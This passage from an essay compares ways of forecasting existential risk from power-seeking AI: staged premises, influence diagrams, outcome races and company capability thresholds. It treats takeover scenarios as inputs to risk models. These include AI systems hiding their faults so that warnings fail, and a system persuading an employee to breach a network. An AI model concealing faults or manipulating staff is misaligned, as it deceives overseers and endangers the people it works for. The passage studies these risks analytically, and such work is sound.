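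$$\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.6^6 \approx 52\%$$

which is twice the 26 percent that comes from multiplying the separate figures. Multiplication gives the right answer only if the forecaster raises the estimate after each step:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, given that all earlier steps happened | 80% | 85% | 89% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

In this example, any probability below 97 percent for the last step is an error, but few people would assign one that high to the last step of an argument about the future of AI.

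Carlsmith's premises could easily share causes in this way. If alignment is hard because abilities appear suddenly during training, the same suddenness would make it harder to stop a system that was already doing damage. The fifth premise should then be more probable if the third is true.

*Multiple stage fallacy* lists two further problems. Forecasters may treat a step as necessary when the outcome could happen without it. They also tend to choose moderate probabilities, so anyone can drive an estimate towards zero by adding steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who named the fallacy, calls the whole approach "a doomed methodology".

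The programmer Jeff Kaufman had estimated, stage by stage, the chance that people frozen after death would ever be revived, and Yudkowsky criticised the estimate. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and that he saw only one serious route to revival. He concedes that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he says businesses routinely estimate sales by working out how many people will get through each stage of a purchase, and that this works much better than guessing the final number directly.

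The comparison supports staged reasoning in general more than it supports Carlsmith's numbers. A business can correct its estimates by counting how many customers reach each stage, but nobody can make such counts for the disempowerment of humanity.

Carlsmith defends dividing a claim into steps because a forecaster who doesn't may overlook how many things have to be true. He made the same point to readers of the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, adding that he didn't think giving up the practice was a solution. As a check, he also wrote a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent. It gives 4.6 percent, so halving the number of premises didn't raise his estimate. This is weak evidence against the objection, because he admits he had grown used to thinking in terms of six premises.

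The superforecasters' figures are more troubling. They gave the last three premises probabilities of 25, 5 and 40 percent, which multiply to 0.5 percent. Even if the first three premises were certain, the product would be half of the 1 percent the group gave for all six together. A group's typical answers don't have to multiply exactly, although one person's should. Still, the product is lower than the group's overall estimate, as critics of staged estimates would expect.

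*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, in which a forecaster can make an event look too likely by listing many separate ways for it to happen. Six independent routes to catastrophe at 5 percent each give a total probability of 26 percent, and at 10 percent each they give 47 percent. Small overestimates for each route accumulate, as small underestimates do in a chain.

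The choice between the two depends on what the forecaster treats as the default outcome. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith frames the task as avoiding catastrophe rather than reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The review compares this to an objection from Nate Soares, who thinks it may be more natural to see many routes to disaster than one narrow path. Soares's own version has three premises and gives more than 77 percent. Much of the difference from Carlsmith's 5 percent comes from disagreement about alignment, which Soares considers far harder, but part may come from whether a forecaster asks what must go wrong or what must go right.

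### Influence diagrams

A tree of premises follows one scenario, but real causes often branch and rejoin. An influence diagram can show these connections by representing each uncertain quantity as a node and each direct influence as an arrow. Software then calculates how a change in one node affects the others.

The MTAIR (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) project built a diagram of this kind around Carlsmith's premises in 2023. Users can enter their own probabilities or select those of the experts who reviewed his report. They can also give weight to broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe. The median reviewer's figures imply a risk of about 9 percent. The modellers also fitted a distribution to the reviewers' answers, which implies that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17 percent and one in twenty above 27 percent.

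One important way the difficulty of alignment affects the outcome is through warning signs, which are smaller failures that reveal the problem while people can still respond. In MTAIR's numerical model, warning signs affect the result only through the user's estimates for Carlsmith's later premises. Participants in a workshop on the model wanted to separate the steps further, partly because developers who detect misalignment may decide not to deploy the system.

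Some invented numbers show what a fuller diagram would add. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, there is a 50 percent chance of a warning sign. Catastrophe then has a 20 percent chance after a warning and a 40 percent chance without one. If alignment is easy, neither warnings nor catastrophe occur. The total risk is

$$0.4 \times (0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.4) = 12\%$$

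The possibility of a warning lowers the risk in this world from 16 to 12 percent. But when a warning occurs, the estimated risk rises to 20 percent, because the warning shows that alignment is hard. The diagram therefore needs two arrows from the warning, one to what people believe about alignment and one to how they respond.

Now suppose systems get better at hiding their faults, and the chance of a warning falls from 50 to 20 percent. The risk rises to 14.4 percent, but a gap variable based only on the difficulty of alignment would not change, because alignment is no harder than before.

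MTAIR's most instructive sensitivity test examines uncertainty about the estimates. It starts from Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate, which is the product of six probabilities, and spreads each probability over a wider and wider range. The median result falls to about 0.75 percent, but the mean hardly changes, so the lower median doesn't show that uncertainty reduces the risk. Most combinations give a low result because one very low probability is enough to make the product small, but a few combinations of high probabilities keep the mean up.

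The mean is the right figure for someone who wants the overall probability of catastrophe. The median can move in the opposite direction if the forecaster instead treats catastrophe as the default and assumes that six things have to go right to prevent it. Spreading the estimates then lowers the median chance of success, which makes catastrophe look more likely.

The mean stays steady only because the model varies the six estimates independently. For any two uncertain factors $x$ and $y$,

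$$E[xy] = E[x]\,E[y] + \text{cov}(x, y)$$

where the last term, the covariance, is positive if the factors tend to be high together. The same person's optimism or pessimism probably affects several premises at once, which would raise the mean. The MTAIR model doesn't include this, so it expresses doubt about each premise better than doubt about the whole picture behind them.

### Changing the structure of the model

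All these tests change the numbers but keep the order of events the same. Structural uncertainty analysis measures how much the result depends on that order and on which events the model includes.

Carlsmith's tree has no date for solving alignment, so it can't directly represent a world in which dangerous systems take decades to arrive and researchers solve alignment first. A health-economics modeller tested how much this matters by turning a similar tree into a race between three outcomes: a catastrophe from AI that has escaped control, a complete solution to alignment, and an unrelated catastrophe such as a pandemic. The simulation used dates from a survey of people interested in AI risk and ran thousands of times.

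The risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI was 9.8 percent with the original structure and 6.7 percent with the race, about a third lower. The modeller kept the probability of each step at its average from the survey, so the drop came from the new structure. Part of the drop came from simulations in which another disaster happened first, so that part is not an improvement in safety.

The result also shows that a lag in years can hide the cases where alignment comes first. The median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and the median date for alignment was 2060, so by the medians alignment arrives three to six years too late. But alignment came first in about a fifth of the answers, and the simulation could count those cases.

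In the same model, moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had more time. This result assumes that alignment research is limited by time. If it is limited by money, or by access to systems that don't exist yet, the extra decades would reduce the risk less.

The weakest assumption is that alignment is a single event that ends the danger. A model in which methods could stop working on later systems would probably give a higher risk, while allowing for partial solutions would lower it. The modeller admits to having no special knowledge of alignment and says some survey questions were ambiguous, so 6.7 percent isn't necessarily a better estimate than 9.8 percent. But one structural choice changed the estimate by a third, which is as large as many changes that forecasters make to individual probabilities.

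### Thresholds for each dangerous capability

AI companies have to decide whether to release a particular model, often without any agreed probability of catastrophe. Their safety frameworks therefore divide the problem by type of danger. For each domain, the company defines levels of capability and the safeguards that each level requires. In symbols, a release needs

$$s_d \ge r_d(c_d) \quad \text{for every domain } d$$

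where $c_d$ is the model's capability in that domain, $r_d$ is the protection this calls for and $s_d$ is the protection in place.

Each condition resembles a small gap variable, but the company never adds them up. Excellent protection against biological misuse can't make up for weak protection against cyberattacks, so the company avoids the risk of weighting the domains incorrectly.

OpenAI's framework, revised in 2025, has two levels. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level could open new routes and needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI places GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. That rating determines which safeguards the company must apply to the model's cyber abilities, but it doesn't imply the same level for biology.

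Anthropic makes a similar distinction within a single domain. It treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. The model therefore needs the CB-1 protections but not the CB-2 ones. An average of all its abilities would be useless for that decision, because a large improvement in coding could raise the average without making the model more useful to someone building a weapon.

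Alignment has a smaller role here than in Carlsmith's tree. Where the main danger is a malicious user, a company relies on refusals, monitoring and limits on access. Whether the model shares its developers' goals matters more for dangers it could cause by itself. A framework that covered only misuse would treat two models alike if they reached the same weapons threshold, even if one was much more likely to act against instructions.

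The thresholds don't measure total risk either. Suppose a company judges that its safeguards leave a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in each of five domains. It may consider each risk acceptable, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9 percent. A model just below a threshold can also be almost as dangerous as one just above it, even though the company's policy requires far less protection for it.

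### Components that interact

Assessing dangerous capabilities one at a time can miss the risks they create together. A system might fall below the threshold for concern in both hacking and persuasion, yet still get into a company's network by persuading an employee to open the part it couldn't break into.

Sienicki and Sienicki write misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure as separate pathways, and then warn against treating them as independent. Competition can weaken safeguards, for example, and a malicious user can direct an autonomous system. They suggest one form for the danger score of a single pathway. With only two factors, $x$ and $y$, it becomes

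$$\rho = \sigma(b_0 + b_1 x + b_2 y + b_{12}\,xy)$$

The factors might be a system's autonomy and its access to outside tools, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The last term represents the interaction between the factors. Suppose each factor is 1 if present and 0 if absent, with $b_0 = -5$, $b_1 = b_2 = 1$ and $b_{12} = 2$. Either factor alone gives a score of 0.018, while both together give 0.27, compared with 0.047 if there were no interaction. An assessor who checked each factor separately would therefore miss most of the risk.

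Sienicki and Sienicki have no measured values for these coefficients, and they don't present the score as a probability. Their equation shows what a complete model would need and how far the available evidence falls short. Safeguards raise the same difficulty, since protections in different domains may fail together if they share a monitoring system or staff.

Separate components can also mislead someone who watches only one of them. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the risk of permanent loss into two parts:

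$$P(\text{permanent loss}) = p\,(1 - Q) + P(\text{permanent loss without a catastrophe})$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and $Q$ is the chance that humanity avoids permanent loss if one happens. Suppose a new safeguard prevents most of the milder catastrophes, so $p$ falls from 10 to 4 percent. The catastrophes that remain are worse on average, so $Q$ falls from 80 to 60 percent. Someone who tracked only $Q$ would think humanity had become less safe, although the first part of the risk, $p(1-Q)$, has fallen from 2 to 1.6 percent. The second part covers outcomes such as a gradual loss of human influence, which might never cross a threshold designed to prevent a sudden disaster.

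### More detail and more guesswork

Adding components makes assumptions visible but also requires more of them. Six yes-or-no variables have 64 possible combinations, so a complete description needs 63 probabilities. Carlsmith needs only six because he follows a single path. If each variable in an influence diagram depends directly on at most two others, the modeller may have to guess up to 19 probabilities.

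Errors in the inputs also compound. If each of six premises is typically wrong by a factor of 1.35, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.1. If one mistaken belief shifts all six in the same direction, the factor is about 6. Detailed models are therefore most error-prone when their parts share a cause, which is also when treating the parts as separate is least accurate.

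Estimating the gap directly doesn't remove this uncertainty. The forecaster still has to judge how deceptive AI systems might be and whether people would respond in time, and may do so without noticing. In practice, whether to estimate the gap directly or keep its components separate depends on the question the model is meant to address.

| Method | Better than a single gap for | Worse than a single gap for |
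|---|---|---|
| Tree of premises | finding the step on which two forecasters disagree | following change from month to month |
| Influence diagram | working out how a warning should change beliefs and policy | giving a quick estimate from two measurements |
| Race between outcomes | estimating what a delay would achieve | describing alignment that improves gradually and never finishes |
| Thresholds by domain | choosing safeguards for a particular model | summarising the overall trend across the industry |

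A tree is a poor monitoring tool because its inputs are judgments about whole decades. If capability doubled over the summer while alignment research made no progress, Carlsmith's premises would provide no rule for changing the 40 percent. A gap variable, or a hazard model that takes capability and safety knowledge as separate inputs, can produce a new figure each month if someone has justified how much safety progress it treats as offsetting a given gain in capability.

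A company can apply domain thresholds to a model immediately, without agreement on the probability of human extinction, but a government can't add up the results to learn whether the industry is moving too fast.
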